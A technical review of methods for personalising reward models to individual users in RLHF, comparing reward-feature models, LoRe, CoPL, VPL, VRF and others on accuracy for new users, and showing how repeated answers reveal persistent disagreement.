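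The text came from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses with about 61,000 pairs for training and 985 for testing. By default there were 60 annotators, each with a 70% chance of liking any given feature. The researchers then drew 500 new users in the same way, adapted the model to each of them and measured how often it predicted their choices on the test pairs. A common model, which ignored differences between people, was right 62.6% of the time. The reward-feature model with 32 features did better once it had enough answers:

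| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, the common model would serve the user better. Most of the improvement comes within the first 30 answers, although the figure for 30 is uncertain by about 8 percentage points. Even 30 answers can't determine 32 weights, so the result also depends on where gradient descent starts and stops.

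Accuracy rose with the number of annotators, as the theory predicts. But the researchers lengthened training in proportion, so each annotator always supplied about the same number of answers. The experiment therefore shows that adding annotators and answers together improves accuracy. It does not test how to divide a fixed number of answers among annotators. Each annotator also gave an unrealistically large number of answers. With 60 annotators, training used 192,000 answers, or about 3,200 from each.

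The adapted model also chose better responses. Two larger Gemma models generated 40 responses to each test question, and the adapted model and the common model each picked the one with the highest predicted reward. The adapted model's pick more often had the higher true reward for the user, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

### Comparisons with other models

One alternative is to train a common model and then learn new weights for each user on the 1,024 features of its last layer. With ten answers per user, this reached 62.9%, hardly better than the common model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between annotators do not capture the differences between people. This is plausible, but the comparison also changes the number of weights per user from 32 to 1,024, and ten answers are much less adequate for learning the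 larger number.

They also tried an architecture based on Park and colleagues' work, in which a small network on top of a frozen language model learns its features together with the new users' weights. It reached only 52% to 55% with ten answers and 56% to 57% with 100, probably because it had too many parameters to learn from so few answers. This result is little evidence for or against Park and colleagues' theory, which also covers keeping the representation frozen for a new user.

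Two chatbots, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received ten of a user's past choices in the prompt and scored no better than chance. Both date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result does not show what a current model could do. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the chatbots did not use the examples and instead applied a general standard of response quality, which had little to do with vowels or adverbs. This is supported by a further test with a user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, where Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten.

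The reward-feature model did about as well as variational preference learning (VPL), scoring 61.6% to VPL's 61.5% with two to eight answers. VPL uses a second network to turn a user's answers into a short list of numbers that describes the user. This comparison used four artificial people, each of whom cared about a single quality such as honesty. The same four were used for training and testing, so the comparison does not show how either method handles a new person.

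In a test closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models in place of people. Developers had trained these models on human choices, so each one reflects the pooled taste of some group. Barreto and colleagues used eight of them to judge UltraFeedback responses and ten for PersonalLLM, a collection with eight responses per question from different chatbots. They trained on all but one of the reward models, adapted to the remaining one using 50 of its answers, and repeated this for each. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the common model and the version that adapts only the last layer. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which makes personal differences easier to see but exaggerates how often they matter.

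### Other ways of sharing

PReF has the same formula as the reward-feature model but learns the features differently. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training answers in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses. They use singular value decomposition to extract the table's main patterns, which serve as starting values for the features and weights. Training then adjusts both to make the answers more probable. Without these starting values, the results varied much more between training runs.

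The table is useful only if several people judge the same pairs, and most public collections lack this overlap. PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, has none. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed without overlap, so they added artificial judgements from a language model. Overlap is not strictly necessary, however, if the network generalises well enough to link different pairs with similar texts.

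In Shenfeld and colleagues' main test, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two preferences such as short responses or formal ones, and also judged the results. It chose PReF's personalised responses over the original ones 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. Fifteen questions chosen to be informative worked better than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the learned features on 28 volunteers. After 15 answers, the volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. But no volunteer received responses personalised for someone else, so some of this preference may be for changes that most people would like.

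*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts each person's weights in the same way as PAL, so each learned feature is a complete reward function and each person's reward is a weighted average of them. An existing reward model computes 4,096 numbers for each response, and LoRe learns only a linear map from these numbers to the features. On PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of new users' choices after about four answers from each, while a single model shared by all users predicted 61.0%.

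Later tests by other researchers did not reproduce this advantage. On PRISM, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, measured 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for a common model. On artificial users whose rewards were mixtures of PersonalLLM's ten reward models, Bose and colleagues had reported 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for a common model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports 88.6% for LoRe and 90.5% for the common model. In the same test, PReF scored 94.4% for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users. Both later papers propose competing methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune LoRe and PReF carefully. But the common model also did better in their tests than in the original ones, which suggests that part of LoRe's reported advantage came from a weak baseline.

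*CoPL* (Choi, Cho et al., 2025) borrows from collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers liked. It builds a graph that links each annotator to the responses they chose or rejected. A neural network passes information along these links to produce a list of numbers describing each annotator, so two annotators can get similar lists even if they never judged the same pair. The list determines which of several small add-ons to a language model computes that annotator's rewards.

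CoPL describes a new user by averaging the descriptions of existing annotators instead of running a regression. It uses annotators who liked some of the same responses as the new user, and gives the most weight to those whose predicted preferences best match the new user's answers. This requires the new user to judge some responses that annotators have already judged.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial annotators in two or four groups with different priorities. With four groups and 16 answers from each new user, CoPL predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, compared with 55.7% for a common model. With two groups and eight answers, the gap was only about one point, because the groups agreed on many pairs. The common model was right on 74.5% of the pairs the groups agreed on and 49.9% of those they disagreed on. A model given everyone's group and all the training answers reached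 61.3% with four groups and 64.7% with two. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from the difficulty of predicting choices from the text, and more answers from the user would not remove them.

### Learning where to start

When a user gives too few answers to determine the weights, the starting point matters. Meta Reward Modeling, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, learns a good one. For each annotator, it sets aside 10% of the answers and uses them to take one step from the common starting weights w₀:

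w = w₀ − α∇L(w₀),

where L is the loss on those answers and α sets the size of the step. It then measures how well the new weights predict the annotator's other answers, and changes w₀ and the features to improve that prediction. Annotators whose answers are hard to predict count for more. A new user's weights also start from w₀.

Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of new users' choices on PRISM, 0.7 percentage points more than a single model shared by all users, with the same underlying reward model as most of its competitors. A newer underlying model raised this to 65.2%. Using more than two features brought no noticeable gain. With two features, a person's ranking of responses depends only on the direction of their weights, which is a single angle. Either people's tastes in these datasets differ in few ways, or there are too few answers to detect more.

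For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, accuracy was 37.9%, below chance. This is partly due to random variation. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each user had ten test answers, accuracy for the worst tenth would still be about 37%.

The table compares the results for new users. PReF does not appear because its main results are win rates for generated responses.

| Method | New users | Answers from each | Accuracy | Common model |
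|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Artificial, 13 features | 10 | 70.5% | 62.6% |
| Reward-feature model | Artificial, 13 features | 30 | 76.6% | 62.6% |
| LoRe | Artificial, mixtures of ten reward models | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe | People in PRISM | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| LoRe | People who judged Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| CoPL | Artificial, two groups | 8 | 63.9% | 62.8% |
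| CoPL | Artificial, four groups | 16 | 61.6% | 55.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | People in PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | People who judged Reddit summaries | 50 | 69.5% | 68.2% |

Accuracies from different tests are not comparable, but gains over a common model are informative. Excluding LoRe's disputed result on PRISM, the gains are one to three points for real people and up to 14 points for artificial ones.

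### A user with a new criterion

All these methods assume that the annotators' comparisons have taught the network every feature that matters to the new user. They can adapt to a new combination of familiar preferences. In the experiment with 13 features, the model adapted to the new users even though about 95% of them had a combination of likes and dislikes that none of the 60 annotators had.

Restrictions on the weights can prevent a model from representing a user whose preferences oppose the annotators'. Suppose LoRe has learned two reward functions, one that rises with the number of examples and one that falls with length. Every weighted average of the two favours examples or is indifferent to them, so LoRe cannot represent a student who dislikes them. A reward-feature model can, by giving examples a negative weight. LoRe could represent this student only if it had also learned a reward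 function that falls with the number of examples, for instance from annotators who disliked them. CoPL has a similar limit, because it always describes a new user by averaging annotators' descriptions.

A negative weight doesn't help if the feature is missing. Suppose a student cares mostly about humour, but no annotator's choices depended on it. Nothing in training would have pushed the network to learn a humour feature, and no weights on the existing features can replace one. The student's estimated weights will then be wrong, just as they would be if an analyst had forgotten to record a feature. More answers from the student would not correct them, and more annotators would help only if some of them cared about humour.

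The network's last hidden layer may still contain information about humour from its original training on text, but learning a weight for each of its 1,024 numbers would take far more answers. Adding a feature by hand is easier, and Barreto and colleagues suggest it for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. Someone must first notice that the feature is missing, but it would then get a weight in the same regression.

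None of these experiments isolates the effect of a missing criterion. Barreto and colleagues drew annotators and new users from populations with different shares of likes and dislikes, but everyone still judged by the same 13 features. Both models became less accurate, the common model much more so. The test with reward models comes closer, because the held-out model might use a criterion that the others lack. PReF's study with volunteers also comes closer, because their tastes may not match the seven artificial attributes behind its features. Neither study measured how much of a person's preferences the features failed to capture.

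One way to check how well the model fits an individual user is to hold back some of their answers and see how well it predicts them. With ten such answers and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 14 percentage points. Distinguishing 70% from the common model's 62.6% with reasonable confidence would take about 150 held-back answers, five times the 30 that were enough for adaptation.

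## A prior over people, updated by a few answers

Meta Reward Modeling gives every new user the same starting weights, learned from other people. A Bayesian method instead starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how common each kind of preference is in the population. The user's answers then turn the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule. The linear method for driving preferences used the same rule, but its prior was uniform, so it contained no information about other people.

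### Two types of student

Suppose students come in two equally common types. The first type chooses the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and the second type does so 30% of the time. If a new student chooses the shorter answer, the odds that they are the first type rise from 1:1 to 8:3, a probability of about 73%. Each further choice of the shorter answer multiplies the odds by 8/3 again.

| Short choices in a row | Chance of first type | Predicted chance that the next choice is short |
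|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |

Without a prior, the estimated reward gap would be infinite after a person chose the short answer three times in a row. Here the predicted chance that they choose the short answer again can't exceed 80%, because no type in the prior chooses short answers more often than that.

The prior can also let answers to one kind of question change predictions about another. Suppose the first type chooses the more informal answer 70% of the time and the second type 40%. If the student chooses the shorter answer three times, the predicted chance of an informal choice rises from 55% to 68%, although the student has not answered any questions about tone. A few answers can therefore change many predictions, but those predictions are accurate only to the extent that the new student resembles the people whose data formed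 the prior.

### A student of neither type

Suppose a student chooses the shorter answer exactly half the time. A short choice multiplies the odds on the first type by 8/3 and a long choice multiplies them by 2/7, so one of each multiplies them by 0.76. After 50 short and 50 long choices, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of the second type, and the model predicts a short choice 30% of the time. Before any answers, it predicted 55%, which was much closer to the true 50%. More answers can't correct the error, because Bayes' rule only moves weight between the two types and neither describes this student.

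If the prior excludes the true distribution, then under some technical conditions the posterior concentrates near the distributions the prior includes that are closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study where the posterior goes in this case, in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a general version of the result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that show why the conditions are needed. In the two-type example, the model eventually assigns anyone who chooses short answers more than about 56% of the time to the first type, and anyone who chooses them less often to the second.

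When a student is close to the line, both types fit equally badly, yet after 100 answers the posterior puts more than 99% probability on one of them about two times in three. Which one is random. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same behaviour for a uniform prior on two wrong distributions. High confidence in a user's type is therefore no evidence that the user belongs to it.

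A broader prior avoids both problems. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the two-type prior gives some weight to every rate between 0% and 100%, and is equivalent to having already seen 2.96 answers, 1.63 of them short. After three short choices, it predicts (1.63 + 3)/(2.96 + 3), or about 78%, almost the same as with two types. After 50 short choices out of 100, it predicts 50%, which is correct. Restricting the prior to two types therefore doesn't improve these predictions. With many features, however, a prior that rules out very little gives less guidance about questions the user hasn't answered.

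### From types to a hidden vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the types with a user vector z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. Its method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains two networks together on many people's answers.

The first network, the encoder, takes a set of one user's comparisons. In the language experiments, a language model turns each response and its prompt into a list of numbers, and the encoder processes each pair of chosen and rejected responses in the same way. A self-attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair, combines the results. The encoder then outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z, which define a bell-shaped distribution q(z | answers).

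The second network, the decoder, takes a response x and a value of z drawn from this distribution and computes the reward r(x, z). The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards into choice probabilities as usual. Here z can affect the reward in any way the network can learn, whereas in a reward-feature model the reward must be a weighted sum of features.

With two types, an analyst can compute the posterior by hand. With a long vector and a neural network, this would require averaging over every possible z, which is not feasible. VPL instead trains the encoder to approximate the posterior by maximising

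E[log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))] − β · KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)),

where A is the response the user chose over B, the average E is over values of z drawn from q, and p(z) is the prior. Training averages this quantity over users and comparisons.

The first term is the log-likelihood, which rises if the encoder extracts information from the user's answers that helps the decoder predict a choice. In the language experiments, the encoder receives other answers from the same user, and training repeats each choice with four or eight different sets of these answers.

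The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's output from the prior. The usual prior gives every entry of z a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For an entry to which the encoder assigns mean m and variance s², the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). This is zero when the encoder returns the prior. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 it is about 2.3, so if β is 1, moving that far from the prior improves the objective only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.3.

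β determines how strongly the prior constrains the encoder. Poddar and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1 during training on the robot tasks, where they also learned the prior's mean and variance. In the main language experiments, they set β to zero, which removes the second term. The language results therefore show how well an encoder can summarise a user's answers, but provide little evidence about the value of a prior.

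### Reward scale and the choice of questions

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. This is a problem when one robot policy has to learn from all of them, because the largest rewards dominate training. Their solution is to replace each reward with the average probability of beating other items:

r′(x, z) = average over y of P(x over y | z).

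The three answers' rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.81, 0.5 and 0.19. Another user's rewards of 200, 100 and 0 would become 1, 0.5 and 0. Everyone's rewards now lie between 0 and 1, which helped in a task where a robot had to navigate a maze. But this is only a convention for putting users on a common scale, and it does not show which of them cares more.

VPL also uses the distribution over z to choose which questions to ask. It samples many possible questionnaires of two to eight questions, runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers, and keeps the questionnaire whose answers would give the most information about z. A question that everyone answers the same way gives none. VPL chooses the questionnaire once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions, whereas the driving method chose each question based on the previous answers. In the robot tasks, the chosen questions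 achieved the same performance as random ones with half as many answers, and Poddar and colleagues also report that about two chosen questions did as well as about eight random ones.

### Tests with simulated users

All the users in Poddar and colleagues' experiments were artificial. In the robot tasks, they preferred different destinations or different places for household objects. The largest test had 100 users who ranked five places for a bowl, and VPL worked much better for them than models without a user vector.

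There were two language datasets. In the first, Pets, both user types like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. The second uses UltraFeedback responses, which GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each user type cares about only one of these qualities. The encoder received one to four answers for Pets and up to eight for UltraFeedback.

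| Simulated users | Language model | Common model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, cats against dogs | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | Llama 2 (7B) | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The gains with two UltraFeedback user types look large because the researchers removed every pair on which the types agreed, so no common model could do much better than chance. When all users cared only about honesty, VPL scored 77.2% and the common model 77.0%, so the user vector didn't lower the score when users didn't differ.

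VPL also kept its advantage when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers given to the encoder, and more answers made it more robust. When half were reversed, the answers contained no information, and VPL did no better than the common model. But these tests are closer to the two-type example than to real personalisation, because the encoder only had to tell a few familiar types apart.

### An encoder that ignores the answers

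In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL can stop using the user's answers. They trained it on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With four UltraFeedback types, the encoder returned the same distribution for every user at all three values of β they tried. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a common model. Statisticians call this posterior collapse, meaning that the posterior falls back to the prior.

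Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Long texts and noisy choices make it hard for the encoder to find a useful signal early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore z. The decoder can also predict many choices from the text of the responses alone. Once the decoder ignores z, moving the encoder's output away from the prior no longer improves predictions, and the penalty pushes it back. Lowering β does not reliably prevent collapse. With two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest value of β but not at a value ten times larger.

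We can test for this collapse by reversing every answer a user gave, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. The encoder should produce a different distribution over z for each user. In a collapsed model the two distributions were the same, while in a working one the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed about the same.

Kim and Kim's own method trains the encoder to produce this mirror image, allows more complicated distributions than a bell curve, and adjusts how strongly z influences the reward. With four types, it predicted 61.6% of choices correctly with the smaller model and 62.2% with the larger one. When users gave only two to four answers, it predicted 58.1% correctly, just over one percentage point more than the common model.

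However, an encoder can avoid collapse and respond to a user's answers without extracting anything that improves predictions. With two types and a middle value of β, about 90% of the entries of VPL's z varied between users, yet VPL's accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the common model's. The common model scored 62% on these data and 50% in Poddar and colleagues' test, so the two studies' accuracies are not directly comparable.

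### Variational reward factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines a distribution over users with the kind of weighted sums used in LoRe and PReF. Its method, variational reward factorization (VRF), differs from VPL in how it combines a user's answers, what prior it uses and how it computes the reward.

The encoder turns each answer into a separate Gaussian over a hidden vector of 64 numbers, then multiplies these Gaussians together. If one answer gives one of these numbers a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another gives it a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25, the second counts four times as much. The combined mean is (1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6, and the combined variance is 1/5 = 0.2. Every further answer reduces the variance, even if it contradicts the earlier ones, because the encoder sets each answer's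 variance independently of the others. For example, two answers with means of −1 and 1, each with variance 1, combine to give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The model can therefore look more certain about an inconsistent user than it should.

VRF also learns a small number of typical preferences, 8 or 12 in the main tests. Each consists of a reward function and a bell-shaped distribution in the same space as the users. The closer a user's distribution is to a typical one, in both mean and spread, the more weight VRF gives that typical preference's reward function for that user. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The typical distributions together also form the prior, so VRF draws users towards several common tastes, whereas VPL draws them all towards a single centre.

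Uncertainty about the user then reduces the model's confidence in its predictions. Suppose a user's weights on two reward functions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the first function rates response A 3 points above B while the second rates it 1 point below. The average gap μ is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2, and the variance of the gap, v, is 0.75 × (3 − 2)² + 0.25 × (−1 − 2)² = 3. VRF predicts the choice of A with probability

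σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)) = σ(2/1.48) = 0.79.

An ordinary weighted sum would give σ(2) = 0.88. If the user belonged to one of two types with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the exact answer would be 0.78, so VRF's formula approximates that case well. But the same weights could describe someone who firmly holds a mixed preference, for whom 0.88 would be right. VRF treats the weights as uncertainty in both cases. The correction never changes which response has the higher predicted reward, so it can affect accuracy only through training.

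The tests used PersonalLLM's artificial users, people who had judged Reddit summaries, and participants in PRISM. The table gives the accuracy for new users.

| Data | New users | Answers from each | Common model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 1,000 | 9 | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| PersonalLLM, least varied users | 1,000 | 9 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 96.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% |
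| PRISM | 623 | About 10 | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

VRF beat the common model by up to about 5 points for artificial users and by 1 to 2 points for real people. VPL did worse than the common model throughout, although it had done better in the original tests and had nearly tied with the reward-feature model. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest when the user had given just one answer. One binary answer contains little information about a person, so part of this lead probably comes from better shared reward functions.

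Replacing VRF's prior with VPL's standard bell curve lowered accuracy on new users to 91.4% with the most varied artificial users, 60.8% on Reddit summaries and 60.3% on PRISM. With those artificial users and on PRISM, removing the penalty altogether reduced accuracy less than using the standard prior did, so a prior that describes the population poorly can be worse than none.

VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to actual frequencies. On PRISM, the typical gap was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the common model. For Reddit summaries with 150 training answers per annotator, VRF was slightly worse on this measure. Like VPL, VRF adapts to a new user without further training. Adapting took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that fit weights to each user.

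### When nothing is known about the user

Before a user has answered anything, a Bayesian method averages over the prior. In the two-type example, this gives the 55% in the first row. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, handle this case with a generic user vector. In the basic version of their method, P-RLHF, each annotator i has a vector

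eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ,

where e₀ is common to everyone and oᵢ is the annotator's personal offset. An unknown user simply gets e₀. To make e₀ useful on its own, training uses every answer twice, once with the annotator's own vector and once with the generic one. P-RLHF tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, so the reward function is implicit in how the tuning changes the probability of each response.

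Li and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with ten simulated annotators, seven of whom always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For unknown users, the model wrote summaries about as long as those from a model tuned on the pooled data, which followed the majority. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, it wrote nothing. Li and colleagues regard this as optimal for someone who always prefers the shorter summary. That follows from the simulated rule, but no annotator had compared an empty summary with a real one, and few real people would choose the empty one.

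On PRISM, P-RLHF also received participants' descriptions of themselves. With GPT-4o as the judge, its responses won against those of a shared model given the same descriptions in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. Ties counted as wins for both, so chance level is above 50%. Half of the 20 participants were new to P-RLHF and had only the generic vector, which cannot personalise responses by itself.

For someone who has given no answers, P-RLHF's generic vector e₀ serves much the same purpose as the prior average. A Bayesian method updates its prediction after the first answer, whereas P-RLHF continues to use e₀ until someone trains an offset for the new user. P-RLHF also doesn't measure how uncertain that offset is.

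### When the estimate approaches the person's own reward

If the update follows Bayes' rule exactly, a user's own answers eventually outweigh the prior, because the prior adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of each reward function's weight, while the answers contribute more as their number grows. The beta prior in the student example counts as about three answers, so it makes up about half of the estimate after three real answers and 3% after 100. As answers accumulate, the estimate converges to the user's reward function if the model contains that function, the prior gives some weight to functions close to it, and the questions can distinguish it from the others.

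The first condition fails if the hidden vector has too few dimensions. Suppose z is a single number that runs from a taste for short, informal answers to one for long, formal answers. No value of z describes a student who wants short, formal answers, and more comparisons from that student only lead to the value that fits best. Restricting the weights, as PAL and LoRe do, has a similar effect. If VRF's reward functions match the two student types, weights of 0.38 and 0.62 represent the student who chooses short answers half of the time, but no allowed weights represent one who chooses them only 10% of the time.

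A long vector does not guarantee that the model can represent a given person's reward function. In VPL's language experiments, the vectors had 512 or 1,024 entries, but the decoder learned from only two or four types of user, so training did not determine what rewards it should compute for a user unlike any of them.

The encoder must also be accurate, because it only approximates Bayes' rule. A collapsed encoder gives the same estimate after a thousand answers as after none. Even a working encoder has learned from small sets of answers, and its estimate isn't guaranteed to approach the user's reward function when the user supplies many more. VRF's variance shrinks as answers accumulate, but this only means that the estimate settles, possibly at the wrong reward function. With enough answers from one user, an analyst could start from the encoder's estimate and fit z to the answers directly,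 as reward-feature models do with their weights. This would correct the encoder's errors, but not those of a decoder that has never learned a reward like the user's.

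## Two answers known to come from the same person

Methods that learn from other people's answers require a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. If the data are anonymous, an analyst can't group one person's answers to estimate their ideal point, user weights or hidden vector. The smallest useful record links two answers from the same person. Two answers are far too few to reveal a person's reward function, but linking them can show whether people disagree with one another or each person's own answers vary, which no amount of anonymous data can show.

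### An even split

Suppose many students compare the same two replies, one short and one long, and half of them choose each. Each student might be equally likely to prefer either reply every time they are asked. Half of the students might always prefer the short reply and the other half the long one. Or the students might have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer.

| What the students do | Choose the short reply | Contradict themselves if asked twice | Say "no preference" if allowed |
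|---|---|---|---|
| All waver | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly disagree with the other half | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Whether students firmly disagree, waver or guess, a randomly chosen student picks the short reply with probability one half, so no number of anonymous choices can distinguish the three cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any rule for telling two such cases apart from anonymous choices is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The distinction matters because students who firmly disagree need separate reward functions, students who waver do not, and students who guess may need a better question.

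Asking every student the same question twice shows whether they firmly disagree with each other, because students with firm preferences give the same answer both times. Adding a "no preference" option then separates students who are guessing from those who are wavering.

### What anonymous choices leave open

Most questions fall somewhere between these extremes. Count a choice of the short reply as +1, a choice of the long one as −1 and no preference as 0, and let m be the average answer one person would give if we could ask the question endlessly. Someone who chooses the short reply 80% of the time has an m of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Saravanan and colleagues describe each question by three numbers:

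- μ, the average of m over all people, which gives the overall direction of preference;
- τ, the variance of m from person to person, which they call persistent disagreement;
- α, the share of responses that express no preference.

If everyone wavers to the same degree, m is the same for all and τ is zero.

When the form forces a choice, the model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin. Anonymous choices then determine μ, because the share of short choices is (1 + μ)/2. They leave τ and α open within the limits

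α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and every combination inside these limits is possible. Take the two equally common types of student from the example of a prior, who choose the shorter answer 80% and 30% of the time. Together they choose it 55% of the time, so μ is 0.1. An analyst with only anonymous choices could not rule out a τ of 0, with every student choosing the short reply 55% of the time, or a τ of 0.99, with 55% of students always choosing it and 45% never doing so. Nor could the analyst rule out an α of 0.9, with one student in ten wanting the short reply and the rest guessing.

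Guessing causes more trouble when it is biased. If nobody has a preference but people tick the first option 70% of the time when unsure, the data look like a clear preference for that option. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the size of the bias is unknown, even μ is no longer identifiable. Showing the two replies in random order would remove this particular bias.

### What a second answer adds

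Now ask each person the same question twice and multiply the two answers, Y₁ and Y₂. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. If a person's answers are independent draws with average m, the product averages m² for that person. Over the whole population it averages the mean of m², and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m:

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ².

τ is the covariance of the two answers. In the example, students who choose the short reply 80% of the time contradict themselves 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and those who choose it 30% of the time do so 42% of the time. The average is 37%, so the mean product is 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26, and τ is 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25. Two different students disagree 49.5% of the time, which is 12.5 points more than the 37% for one student asked twice. τ is always twice this difference.

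A positive τ means that a personal model could beat a common one on this question, and the pairs of answers put bounds on the improvement. A common model that always predicts the short reply is right 55% of the time. A perfect personal model would be right between 63% and 75.5% of the time for any population with these values of μ and τ, and 75% of the time for the two types of student. It would be right 63% of the time for a population in which 18% always choose the short reply, 8% always choose the long one and 74% choose either with equal probability. Like the two types of student, this population chooses the short reply 55% of the time and contradicts itself 37% of the time, so two answers from each person can't distinguish the two populations.

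The pairs therefore describe the population only in part, and they give even less information about an individual. In the population with coin-tossers, about half of those who choose the short reply twice are tossing a coin. Persistent disagreement may also have little to do with taste, since Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ also includes other stable differences, such as people reading the question differently or applying different criteria.

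### An option to express no preference

Repeated answers don't determine α. The 74% who answer at random might have no preference, or they might waver between two real ones, and either way they would contradict themselves half the time. In this example α could be anything from 0 to 0.74. If the form offers a "no preference" option, α is the share of people who use it, and μ is the share who choose the short reply minus the share who choose the long one. But τ can't be determined without repeated answers, so finding all three numbers requires both the option and the repeats.

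A single "no preference" option lumps together people who like both replies equally, people who can't compare them and people who refuse to answer. Separate options would show the share of each group. Saravanan and colleagues also show that repeating a question with a "no preference" option reveals whether the same people abstain each time, and whether those who abstain more often also lean one way when they do choose. A different extension, comparing three items at a time, can reveal more about how people differ.

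### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three numbers into a rule for what to do with a question. If α is above a threshold, ask a better question. If it is not, personalise when τ is above its own threshold, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. The rule is right for all of Q questions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each question has

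- (32/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) pairs of repeated answers,
- (128/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) single forced choices, and
- (2/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) answers with a "no preference" option.

For one question, with Γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the guarantees require about 15,300 pairs, 61,300 single choices and 960 answers with the extra option. They are conservative, since in the student example the standard error of τ is already about 0.05 after 400 pairs. Even that requires 400 people to answer the same question twice, for every question of interest.

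A simulation used 360 artificial questions, with 512 single choices per question and at most 64 of each other kind of answer. Only the combination of repeats and abstention could recover all three actions. With 64 pairs, though, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, and many of the true values were only 0.13 from the threshold, so the rule must still have been wrong on some questions. All the tests used data generated from the model, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the assumptions describe people.

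### When people remember their first answer

The most doubtful assumption is that a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to appear consistent or to save effort. Suppose people do this 20% of the time and otherwise answer afresh. If everyone is equally likely to choose either option when answering afresh, the true τ is 0, but the two answers agree 60% of the time and the estimate is 0.2. This is above the threshold of 0.15 that Saravanan and colleagues used in their simulation, so following the rule would mean personalising for people who do not differ at all. In the student example, the same amount of copying raises the estimate from 0.25 to about 0.40.

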